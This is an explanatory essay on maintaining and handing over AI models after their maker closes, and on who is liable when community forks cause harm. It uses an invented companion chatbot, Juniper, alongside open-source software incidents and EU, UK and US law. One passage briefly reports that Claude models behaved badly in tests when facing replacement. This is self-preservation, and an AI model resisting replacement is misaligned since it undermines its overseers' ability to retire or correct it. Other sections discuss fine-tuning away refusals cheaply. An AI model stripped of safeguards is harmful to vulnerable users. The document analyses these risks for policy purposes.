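The risk of accidental harm may well increase once a model's maker closes. While the maker is active, users can return to an official version and expect some warning about newly found weaknesses. Afterward, anyone who wants an update has to rely on forks, each of which may have lost some safeguards in fine-tuning. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. By the time a model is abandoned, nearly everyone able to test it and notice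 such losses may have moved on, even if its remaining users depend on it heavily.

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't download the model, remove its safeguards and share the result. Publishing the weights for people who miss the model would let anyone do this. Newer open models are already more useful to hackers, so the most serious concern would be forks that kept GPT-4o's appeal to lonely people but removed whatever restraint it had.

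## Volunteers, stewards and handover arrangements

A careful fork protects people only while somebody maintains it, and users may depend on an abandoned model for years. The insulin developers have kept going mostly as volunteers, although some have burned out. A group like the one looking after Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, might want a steward, meaning an organisation that takes lasting responsibility for a community project. Whether it needs one depends on how volunteer upkeep fails and whether an organisation would fail less often.

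### How volunteer upkeep fails

In April 2014, security researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the claimed length, so the server returned up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. An outside contributor had written the code in 2011, and one of the project's few core developers had reviewed it without noticing the missing check. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote afterwards that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year and that only one person worked on the project full time.

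OpenSSL had peer review, but too few people to do it well. Large technology companies had relied on it for years before they began helping to pay for its upkeep after Heartbleed.

The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, exploited a tired maintainer. Lasse Collin had maintained the program for years as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many of the world's servers.

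Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about a month later because logging in to a test machine was taking half a second longer than usual. Few people had installed the new version by then. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and had put a crucial piece only in the packages people downloaded, not in the public code. Someone who reviewed every public change could therefore have missed the backdoor.

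Juniper's volunteers would be easier to deceive in this way. If someone who had helped for two years offered a fine-tuned version, the others couldn't read its weights to see what else the training had taught it. They could ask for the training data and repeat the fine-tuning, or at least require a second trusted person to run the tests and publish the release. A steward could check the identity of anyone able to publish releases and pay a second maintainer, so that an exhausted volunteer wouldn't have to accept the first offer of help. But an employee can also be dishonest, and Freund could investigate the backdoor only because the software was open to him.

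Most abandoned projects stop without an announcement. Courtney Miller and colleagues studied widely used packages on npm, a library of reusable JavaScript code, and found that abandonment was common and that many projects relying on an abandoned package did nothing about it. Projects removed the package faster when its maintainers had explicitly declared its end of life. So maintainers who can no longer fix anything can still protect people by announcing that they have stopped.

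### The ageing software beneath a model

The programs that run a model need repairs, even though its weights don't wear out. Amazon, Meta and individual contributors maintained TorchServe, a program for running models on a server. PyTorch's *TorchServe* page lists it as the default way to run PyTorch models on the cloud services Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI. The page now opens with a warning that the maintainers plan no more updates, bug fixes or security patches. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to 6 August 2025 and lists the project as archived, with 444 open issues and 883 forks. Support from large companies therefore doesn't guarantee lasting maintenance.

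Before TorchServe's maintainers stopped work, they made the program safer by requiring a secret token with every request by default. But on the page that describes this default, the example commands for running a language model turn the check off. A volunteer who copied those commands to set up Juniper would start without the safeguard, and nobody plans to correct the page.

Flaws in the software that runs a model can also endanger users, even if the model itself is perfectly preserved. Many developers train and run models with the free software PyTorch. Its usual files could contain code as well as weights, so PyTorch offered a setting meant to load only the weights. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces a report by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, who showed that a malicious file could still run an attacker's commands with that setting on, although PyTorch's documentation had described it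 as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

Suppose Juniper's maker closed in January 2025 and left the system running on PyTorch 2.5.1. The volunteers froze everything, as a careful test programme requires, and Juniper still passed every test. In May a stranger offered them a livelier version of the weights. When they loaded the file to test it, code hidden inside copied every user's conversations to the stranger's computer. No test of Juniper's replies would have detected the problem. The volunteers could have avoided it by updating PyTorch or by accepting only files in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors. But each PyTorch update might slightly change the model's output, so they would have to repeat their safety tests.

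To make such choices, volunteers need to know which of their components still get repairs. OpenEoX is a proposed standard for announcing this in machine-readable form. Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat backed its white paper, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025). *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (Harband and Roguski, 2026) describes its four milestones: general release, the end of sales, the end of security support and the end of all support. Juniper's maker could have used these milestones to announce that it would stop fixing security flaws in March but leave the servers on until June. Parents could then have decided whether to let their children use Juniper in between.

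OpenEoX was still in development in April 2026. Common Lifecycle Enumeration, a lighter standard, reached version 1.0 in December 2025 (Ecma International, *Common Lifecycle Enumeration Specification*, 2025). Harband and Roguski, who each work on one of the two standards, say a lone maintainer can use Common Lifecycle Enumeration to announce that a version has reached its end of life or that a project has been renamed. It can also record a change of owner, which would help Juniper's former users find the group now responsible for it.

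Without such records, users of AI models have to keep their own. The University of Texas at Dallas's *CometAI Deprecated Model List* gives end-of-life dates for the models on the university's internal AI service. It lists 18 September 2026 as the end date for a version of Meta's Llama modified by Nvidia, and "None at this time" as the replacement. Such dates can also trigger action. Blue Team Con's *The End Is Just the Beginning of Better Security* (2026) reports that a February 2026 directive from the American cybersecurity agency CISA requires federal agencies to find and replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks.

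A foundation can make sure that someone announces when a project is ending. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, looks for inactive ones and invites public comment for at least a week before closing them, as in its *Eclipse Open Standard Business Platform 2026.10 Termination Review* (2026).

### Tidepool takes on the community's code

Tidepool Loop is the best-documented case of an organisation taking responsibility for software that a community wrote. Nate Racklyeft developed the original Loop, an iPhone app that adjusts insulin pumps, and published it for free. Howard Look, whose daughter has type 1 diabetes and used the app, ran Tidepool, a nonprofit that made software for diabetes data. In October 2018 Tidepool announced that it would turn Loop into an officially supported product, approved by regulators and available from Apple's App Store. It hired some of the people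 who had worked on the app.

*Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*, a case study from the Digital Medicine Society, explains that the timing was good. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had been reviewing each automated insulin system as a whole, so a change to one part could require reviewing everything again. In 2018 it began introducing separate approval routes for sensors, pumps and the software that connects them. A nonprofit that made neither sensors nor pumps could now submit just an app for review.

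The Helmsley Charitable Trust and the diabetes charity JDRF contributed $6 million, according to MedTech Dive. Individual donors and device makers also supported the work, so the full cost may have been higher. Tidepool submitted the app in December 2020. The FDA cleared it 767 days later, on 23 January 2023, according to database entry *K203689*.

### What clearance required

Volunteers could publish the original Loop whenever they thought it was ready, but Tidepool had to give the FDA evidence on a long list of subjects before it could sell its version. Innolitics' *Tidepool Loop* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which describes that evidence.

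Tidepool had to list the hazards it could reasonably foresee, link each one to a safeguard and show that the safeguard worked in the finished app. It stopped users from setting a glucose target below 87 milligrams per decilitre or a glucose safety limit below 67. In a list of planned changes to the community's app (Tidepool, 2019), it had also proposed "medically appropriate guardrails", which were limits or warnings for background insulin, carbohydrate ratios, large single doses and other settings.

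Tidepool ran nine rounds of user testing while it designed the app, then watched 51 people, including children with their caregivers, carry out critical tasks on the final version. It tested what happened when the app lost its connection to the pump. The app had to keep time-stamped records of doses, settings and calculations so that somebody could reconstruct an accident. Tidepool also gave the FDA an inventory of every software component in the app, noting which ones their makers still supported. Juniper's volunteers could use the same kind of inventory to catch an outdated copy of PyTorch.

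Tidepool had to plan how to train doctors and patients, and agree with pump and sensor makers on who would investigate complaints and report injuries. Volunteers can write code without settling these questions, but a patient whose pump gives too much insulin needs to know whom to call, and a pump company needs someone with the authority to sign an agreement.

The clinical evidence came from the community. In an observational study by Lum and colleagues, researchers at the Jaeb Center had followed 872 people using the original app, 606 of them new to it. Only 175 of the 872 matched the people for whom Tidepool wanted clearance. They were at least six years old and had kept their settings within Tidepool's new limits at least 90% of the time. Their average time in the normal glucose range rose from 62% to 70%.

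Those 175 people had 23 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, a rate of 42 per 100 patient-years. That is far below the 192 they reported for the three months before the study, but more than twice the 18.7 that Lum and colleagues reported for new users. Only 14 people had these episodes, and the two analyses may have counted episodes differently, so the higher rate is not good evidence that the limits made Loop more dangerous, but it doesn't support the natural assumption that they made it safer either.

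The FDA acknowledged that the study was too small to compare rates of emergencies and that its participants weren't typical patients. It cleared the app but said it would order another safety study once people were using the product. No one can impose such a condition on volunteers, who may have neither the money to run a study nor a legal entity that a regulator could require to run one.

### A cleared app with no pump

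Patients still couldn't use the app. Tidepool ended its announcement with the disclaimer "Tidepool Loop is not available for use." The app needed a pump that the FDA had cleared to take commands from another company's software, and none was on sale. Medtronic had stopped developing a compatible pump, and Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, was concentrating on its own automated system. The community's version already worked with Omnipods and older Medtronic pumps, without either company's help.

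The algorithm finally reached patients in someone else's product. The engineering company DEKA rewrote Tidepool Loop in another programming language to run on a pump instead of a phone. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, DEKA compared the two programs instead of repeating the clinical study. It first compared individual parts of the programs, running every line. It then gave both programs 25 sets of inputs and compared their calculations, and ran 15 simulated days with events such as meals, exercise and lost sensor signals. Finally, it ran about a million randomly generated days through both.

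The results matched in 99.76% of the simulated days. DEKA examined each of the roughly 2,400 days that did not match and traced the mismatches to tiny differences in how the two computers rounded numbers. For example, if one program predicted 69.9999 and the other 70.0001, a rule that applied below 70 would affect only the first.

Juniper's volunteers could borrow this method when they moved the model to new serving software, but they would see many more differences. A rounding error can change one word of a language model's output, and all the text after it may then change too. The volunteers would therefore have to compare how safe the replies were rather than check for identical text.

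The twiist pump system received clearance in March 2024, and Sequel Med Tech launched it in July 2025, almost seven years after Tidepool's first announcement. It is now available throughout the United States, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*. Diabettech's *A "twiist" of Fate* speculatively estimates that it had 2,000 to 5,000 users at the end of 2025. diaTribe's *twiist* reports that Sequel added a sensor that lasts a year. In *Diabetes Dialogue* in October, Bellini (2026) discussed a new clearance for people with type 2 diabetes.

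The future of the community's algorithm in Sequel's pump isn't under Tidepool's control and depends partly on Sequel's sales. In January 2026 Sequel agreed to offer a rival algorithm, made by Diabeloop, on the same pump (Diabeloop, 2026), which will give patients more choice. Diabettech expects a full American launch in 2027 and thinks the rival will suit more people, because it can manage glucose when users don't enter their meals.

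### What the users gave up

People who move from the original Loop to the cleared version lose some control over their treatment. They need a prescription, and they can't set a glucose target below 87 mg/dL, connect an unapproved pump or try a new feature as soon as a volunteer finishes it. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop for only two brands of insulin and told people not to use it if they were pregnant or took certain other diabetes drugs, because nobody had tested it in those groups. Four in five of the people whose experience supported the application were outside the group it covered.

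Updates are also slower, but the FDA agreed in advance on the tests that a new pump or sensor would have to pass, so Tidepool could add one without another full submission. A change that didn't follow the agreed procedures might need a new review.

Patients who want the old freedoms can still use the community's Loop. Look told MedTech Dive that there would always be a thriving do-it-yourself community, and that Tidepool's version was for people who wanted the reassurance of a prescription and FDA clearance. Other companies benefited too. DEKA, for example, could compare its software with Tidepool's instead of starting again.

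No study has compared injuries among users of the original Loop and of twiist, so Tidepool's history can't show whether an accountable organisation makes the software safer. It does help distinguish the work volunteers can do from the work that needs an organisation. Volunteers wrote a good algorithm and taught thousands of people to use it. The tasks that needed an organisation involved contracts, money and duties that continue after a particular person leaves. Juniper's volunteers could fine-tune the model without a steward, but they would struggle to guarantee that somebody would still answer reports of self-harm five years later, including on holidays.

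A steward also has to pay its staff. Tidepool had about $2 million in cash and unpaid invoices in 2022, and planned to support itself with donations, grants and income from its services. In 2024 it was encouraging clinics with more than 250 patients on its system to consider a premium version. If that income disappeared, the steward could abandon the software, just as the original maker might have.

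### Five ways to hand over a model

A maker that wants to stop can choose among arrangements that give outsiders very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change them | Who can patch or withdraw them | Who pays | Tried for AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone | Each user can patch a copy; nobody can withdraw them all | Each user or host | Yes, including xAI's Grok |
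| Transfer to a steward | The steward | The steward | The steward, unless it lets people download them | Donors, customers or members | Rarely; mostly for AI software |
| Escrow | A neutral keeper, then named recipients | The recipients, after release | The recipients, within their agreement | Usually the maker or its customers, in advance | No well-known release after a bankruptcy |
| Hosted access only | The host | The host | The host, for everyone at once | Users, donors or the maker | By makers, for their own older models |
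| Preservation only | The maker | Nobody, in practice | Nobody is using them | The maker | Yes, by Anthropic |

With open release, the maker only has to publish files. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 and those of a later model, Grok 2.5, in 2025. The Grok-1 release was the raw model, from before the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so it lacked the refusals and conversational style that such training would have added. A maker that publishes an abandoned companion should say which stage of training the weights come from, since users may expect the version they used.

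Transferring a model to a steward makes one group responsible for it, and the weights can stay private. Meta moved PyTorch, which is software for running models, to a foundation in 2022. A foundation that took over Juniper would also have to deal with how the model responded to distressed people, and few software foundations have staff for that.

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral firm holds a copy of the system and releases it when an agreed event occurs. Business customers have long used this to protect themselves in case a software supplier fails. The firm needs a new copy after each update and should check that it runs, or it may release something useless.

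The event that triggers a release also matters. If Character.AI had agreed to release its models as soon as it filed for bankruptcy, outsiders would have had copies, including one of a model trained on children's conversations, while the company was still trying to sell the service. The buyer might have paid much less than $32 million. It would be better to release the models only after the service has been off for 30 days and no successor has taken it over. The agreement should also name recipients who have shown they can run the model and its safeguards.

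Hosted access resembles the sandbox Özcan and colleagues proposed, and somebody has to fund it for as long as people use the model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to keep a few retired models publicly available as this became cheaper and simpler.

Anthropic's firm commitment for now is to preserve its public models and future models that it uses significantly for its own work. When it retires a model, it also writes a report on how people used the model and interviews the model about its development and any preferences about future models. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. Its reasons for preservation include future research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Claude models had also behaved badly in some tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make retirement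 less threatening to them.

The reports could help a future maintainer, but Anthropic hasn't promised to share them with one. It will keep them with the weights, and outsiders can't currently check that the reports or the weights still exist.

A proposal called proof of retention would let outsiders check that a company still has a model's weights without receiving a copy. The company registers a digital fingerprint of the file when it archives the model, and later posts short mathematical proofs that it still has the matching file. One way is to divide the file into blocks and ask the company questions about a random selection, which it can answer only if it has those blocks. If it had lost 1% of the blocks, the chance that a test of 500 would fail to detect the loss is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Storing several terabytes with spare copies might cost about $10,000 over 30 years, far less than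 training a leading model.

The company could still cheat by registering a file full of zeros and keeping that, so an independent auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file contained the model people had used. Proof of retention is also useless once the company has gone. Because the method creates no extra copies for thieves to steal, the maker has the only one, and the last proof would only show former users how recently the model had existed.

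These arrangements can follow one another. While still solvent, Juniper's maker could place the model in escrow and name a steward as the recipient. The steward could offer hosted access for a few years and, if the money ran out, store the weights or publish them after a safety review. Someone would have to decide in advance who could approve publication, because it is the only step that nobody can reverse.

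### What to hand over besides the weights

Under any arrangement that keeps the model in use, the new maintainers need much more than one large file. Juniper's maker should include:

- **Filters and instructions.** The package should contain the system instructions, the conversation format, the content filter and the threshold at which it blocks a message. If another company owns the filter, the maker can at least supply its own written policy and examples of messages that should fail.
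- **Tests and past scores.** The new group needs the questions, the pass marks and the final version's results. The maker should give unpublished questions to the steward privately, so that they don't end up in another model's training data.
- **Known faults.** The engineers had planned to stop Juniper praising people who cut off their friends. If they write this down, volunteers won't mistake the habit for part of its charm.
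- **Incident history.** For each serious case, the maintainers need to know what happened, which version was running and what the company changed, with the user's identity removed.
- **A software inventory.** This should list exact versions and the date when support for each one ends.
- **Contacts.** A former engineer might agree to answer questions for six months. The group also needs to know who supplied the crisis-line information, who reported past security flaws and where users should send new complaints. Embodied named no maintainer when it released OpenMoxie.
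- **Accounts and keys.** Without the app-store account and the keys that mark an update as genuine, volunteers can't repair the app already on people's phones. If the company lets its web address expire, a stranger could buy it and pose as Juniper.

The maker should prepare this package while it still has staff, and update it with every release. It can test the package by giving it and an empty server to two engineers who have never worked on Juniper. They should try to start the service, run the safety tests and block a message about suicide methods. If they have to ask a question, the package is missing something.

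## Who is liable for a community fork

Someone can be hurt even after a careful handover. Suppose the company behind Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, dissolves. In 2027 volunteers fine-tune the model to make its conversation livelier and publish the new weights for free. A charity hosts the file for anyone to download. Another company builds the model into a companion app for older people and sells subscriptions. One customer is Elena, a 61-year-old in Spain with epilepsy. She tells the app that her tablets make her drowsy and she wants to stop taking them, and it praises her for listening to her body. A week later she has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip.

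### The company that sold the app

Elena's best claim is against the company because of a new European Union law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so they must compensate people injured by a defective product even if they took every reasonable care. It counts software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

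Elena would have to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given its intended users and how they are likely to use it. Many older people take regular medication, so a court could well expect an app made for them not to encourage anyone to stop taking it. Elena could claim for her hip and for any medically recognised psychological harm. She couldn't use the directive to claim for a loss of privacy alone.

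Elena would find it hardest to prove why a language model produced a particular reply. Once she had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it would presume a defect if the company refused. If the technology still made proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The court would then presume it, though the company could try to rebut the presumption. But the company has to disclose only the evidence it holds, and it may never have received the volunteers' training data or test results.

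Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, so the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming the volunteers. It could argue that the court should reduce the damages because Elena was partly at fault for stopping her tablets. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to defend, because a few test conversations would have revealed it.

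A more promising defence is that the directive doesn't treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. The company might compare Juniper's reply to a bad paragraph in a health book. Elena could answer that the directive expressly includes AI systems and that her complaint is about how the app responded to her. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish defective software from bad information.

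### The volunteers and the charity

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A fork that made Juniper livelier but less cautious about medicines might well meet both conditions.

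A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed. A programmer who changed only an app's colours could probably prove this. Juniper's volunteers would find it much harder, since nobody can trace the reply to particular weights.

The volunteers are nevertheless probably safe from strict liability, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research. Publishing such software in an open repository isn't commercial in itself, and in principle neither is supply by a non-profit. A file of weights is an awkward fit for the directive's description of open-source software, which refers to source code. This may not matter to unpaid volunteers, since a manufacturer that never supplied the product commercially has a separate defence.

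Small changes to the scenario could change who is liable:

| Change to Elena's case | Who could be strictly liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| She downloads the volunteers' free version and runs it at home | Probably nobody |
| She pays the charity a subscription for its own hosted version | The charity |
| The volunteers give her access only if they can use her chats to make Juniper more entertaining | The volunteers, because they supply the software in exchange for personal data |
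| She buys Juniper in a bedside speaker from a manufacturer outside the EU | The manufacturer, and also its importer or authorised representative in the EU |
| A well-known charity lets the company sell the app under the charity's name | The charity as well as the company |

Chats are valuable to anyone maintaining a companion, so the third case is the easiest for volunteers to fall into by accident. They could reduce the risk by asking users to donate chats without making donation a condition of use.

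The exclusion also doesn't protect the volunteers from every lawsuit, because the directive leaves national negligence law in place. If they had tested Juniper, seen it encourage people to stop taking medicine and published it anyway, Elena could argue that they had been careless. She would have to prove it, identify them and hope they had money or insurance.

### The maker that no longer exists

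If Juniper's original maker still existed, it could argue that the volunteers had introduced the defect after the model left its control. Since it has dissolved, Elena would probably get nothing from it even if the fault had been there from the start. The directive allows but doesn't require member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover damages because the liable company is insolvent or gone.

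People who use abandoned systems may also run out of time to claim compensation, because the right to it usually expires ten years after a product goes on the market. A substantially modified version gets a new ten-year period, but this helps only if somebody is liable for that version.

The rules on control could discourage a solvent maker from arranging a proper handover. Under the directive, a maker controls a product for as long as it can supply updates, and it also controls changes by others that it authorises or consents to. If Juniper's maker had stayed in business, named a steward, approved each new version and kept the keys for issuing updates, it might have remained liable for the steward's mistakes. Its lawyers would probably have told it to hand over the keys and let the steward make its own decisions, even though the maker's engineers knew the most about the system. It is also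 unclear whether an open licence, which lets everyone modify a model, amounts to authorising any particular modification.

### Why a cheap change escapes the AI Act's main test

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems in advance instead of compensating people afterwards. It puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually whoever developed it and first put it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

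Suppose Juniper has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. The original training therefore took:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone removes Juniper's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all:

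6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is 500,000 times the computing used for the fine-tuning in this example. To reach it, the person would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. Methods that edit the weights directly may need less computing than this fine-tuning did. A larger model wouldn't change the ratio, because the number of weights appears in both calculations. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model like Juniper, that threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 70,000 times the computing used for this change.

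The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this requires a case-by-case assessment. Someone who removed the safeguards from one of the world's most capable models might greatly increase its systemic risk with very little computing. A regulator could therefore argue that the modified model had a new provider, even though the change fell far below the one-third computing threshold.

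The European Commission has made that argument harder by saying elsewhere that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, but even a broad reading by a court would be unlikely to cover Juniper. The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Juniper's training took about a fourteenth of that, and removing its refusals would let people use abilities it already had.

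Some researchers want a test based on what the modification does. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to count jailbreaking a model as a substantial modification, but not minor fine-tuning or a new system prompt. A report for the EU's Joint Research Centre considered comparing a model's answers before and after a change, but found it difficult to say how much change makes a new model. Such a comparison suits safeguards because removing a refusal changes the model's answers but takes very little compute. It would also apply to careful volunteers who damaged a refusal by accident, which may be an advantage if they would not otherwise have tested for the damage.

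In Elena's case, the AI Act could leave the model without an existing provider. Its maker has dissolved, and the volunteers used too little computing to replace it as provider. A charity that only hosts the file isn't the provider either, because the Commission assigns that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model. The company has duties as the provider of the finished app. The law firm CMS makes the same distinction in *General-purpose AI models*, where a business that modestly fine-tunes a model and sells it under its own brand is the provider of the system but not of the model.

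Even if the volunteers had counted as providers, the Act would have done little for Elena. It exempts providers of free, open-source models from most of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The volunteers would still have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of their fine-tuning data, but neither would have stopped Juniper from praising her decision.

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which could include AI that makes medical decisions. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must, where relevant, tell them about the system's known limitations and ways of failing. Retraining doesn't count as substantial if the original provider planned for it in the original safety assessment. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and CERRE's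 *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on substantial modification. A dissolved company can't share this information, so the rule gives companies another reason to write down known limitations before they close.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office still prefers technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. A fine wouldn't pay for Elena's care. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar criticism, that the AI Act regulates developers but leaves responsibility for harm after release largely unresolved. The Act could still help her indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume a product defective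 if it didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

### Security duties and stewards

Suppose instead that a thief had used a security flaw to read Elena's conversations and empty her bank account. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Like the liability directive, it largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It treats donations as a sign of commercial activity if they exceed the cost of the work, unless the recipients do not intend to make a profit.

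The Cyber Resilience Act also creates a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards". A steward in this legal sense is an organisation, not an individual, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. It must:

- write and follow a security policy that covers how developers handle flaws and encourages them to report and share what they find;
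- cooperate with the authorities that supervise products on the market;
- report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so far as it takes part in development;
- report serious security incidents affecting the systems it provides for development, and inform affected users.

Juniper's charity might become a steward without meaning to. If it only maintained a free companion for former users, it would probably fall outside the definition. If the app company started paying it regularly to maintain the model, the software would count as intended for commercial use. The charity would then need a security policy, but the Act wouldn't require it to test how Juniper responds to someone with epilepsy.

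Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when they stop providing security updates, either to the public or to a business that commits to fixing flaws. A manufacturer that gives the code to a business can use a contract to keep it private. This is close to the escrow and stewardship arrangements that would suit an abandoned model, but the recital doesn't require it and covers only source code, not weights.

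An importer or distributor who learns that a manufacturer has closed and can no longer meet its obligations must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the users. If a shop had sold Juniper's bedside speaker, it might have to announce the abandonment even if the maker never did. People who only downloaded the model may have no importer or distributor to warn them.

### Insulin software under British law

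Britain has left the EU, so the new directive doesn't govern claims there. The most detailed British analysis of community-built systems, *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law* (Dickson, Bell and colleagues, 2021), concerns insulin software. It concluded that it was unclear who would be liable if such a system hurt someone. Until a court or regulator clarifies the position, the ordinary law of negligence applies. A claimant has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused her injury.

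That law is difficult to apply to developers because so many people write, test and publish the code. In *Do-It-Yourself Diabetes Technology and the Law*, a summary of the group's work, Dickson doubts that singling out one final producer would be fair or useful. British law has also often treated software as a service, not a product, which makes a strict liability claim harder. Developers who publish only source code, which users turn into an app themselves, may still fall under medical device regulation. The British regulator holds that its rules cover such code if it comes with all the information needed to install it.

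A pump maker is easier to identify, but it can argue that the patient used its pump in a way it never intended. The patient might reply that the pump was defective because the maker knowingly left it open to outside commands. Dickson and her colleagues thought the maker's warnings could be enough to rebut this. The maker could also argue that the patient had accepted the risk, given the considerable effort she had put into building the system.

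Parents can less easily argue that they accepted the risk, because it falls on their child. Dickson and colleagues found no court decision on whether parents may choose a home-built insulin system. A court would put the child's welfare first and look at the medical evidence, the alternatives and the family's circumstances. Parents would need good evidence that the system should work at least as well as an approved one. Later clinical trial results should help them, though a judge might still ask whether these parents could install and supervise the system safely.

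Doctors who care for people using open-source automated insulin delivery (OS AID) systems face less legal risk than many of them suppose. The University of Birmingham's *Can Clinicians Be Held Liable for Caring for OS AID Users?* summarises a 2026 book chapter by Victoria Moore and Muireann Quigley, who consider it highly unlikely that a court would find a clinician negligent for providing this care. British courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and whether their reasons for doing so withstand logical analysis. A doctor who explains the risks accurately, including that no regulator has approved the system, should meet that standard, as should one who follows national guidelines when prescribing the sensor and pump.

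Even if a doctor made a mistake, the patient would have to show that it caused her harm. Moore and Quigley point out that she would have installed the software, chosen the settings and managed the system herself, and that these decisions would probably break the causal link between the prescription and the harm. A court could also reduce her damages for her own carelessness. Doctors are most at risk when they give confident technical advice about software they don't understand. Dickson and colleagues warned that a doctor who withheld supplies from a patient already using the devices, simply to stop her automating them, could also be negligent if she came to harm.

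There are no reported lawsuits over open-source insulin software, although patients have sued commercial makers of diabetes devices. The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the software is safe, because injured users may blame themselves, know the volunteers personally or see no point in suing people without money. Without lawsuits, these predictions about developers, parents and doctors also remain untested.

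### If Elena lived in the United States

American regulators have warned patients about home-built systems but haven't banned patients from building them. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* reports that the FDA warned against using unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient accidentally received an insulin overdose. The warning came in 2019, about four years before the agency cleared Tidepool Loop. A company that sold such devices after the warning would struggle to claim it didn't know about the danger, and a patient who used one might find it harder to blame somebody else.

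Also in 2019, the diabetes charity JDRF published *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* (Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson, 2019), a legal guide for companies making parts of these systems. It explains that an American manufacturer is generally not strictly liable if someone substantially changed its product after the sale. But some states make an exception for misuse that the manufacturer should have foreseen, and a few cases extend this to misuse it learned about later. Patients had been modifying pumps publicly for years, so Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson expected claimants to argue that manufacturers should have foreseen it. A maker of open-weight models would find it even harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen modifications, since people fine-tune nearly every popular model.

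American law may also give Elena a smaller share of her damages. Suppose a jury values her injury at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to Juniper's dissolved maker, 30% to the app company and 20% to Elena. In a state that limits each defendant to its own share, the company would pay $300,000 and Elena would lose the $500,000 assigned to the maker. Novacheck and colleagues report that most states have wholly or partly abandoned the older rule, under which one defendant could have to pay the others' shares. The EU directive keeps a version of that rule, so if the company and the maker were both liable, Elena could claim the full $800,000 from the company.

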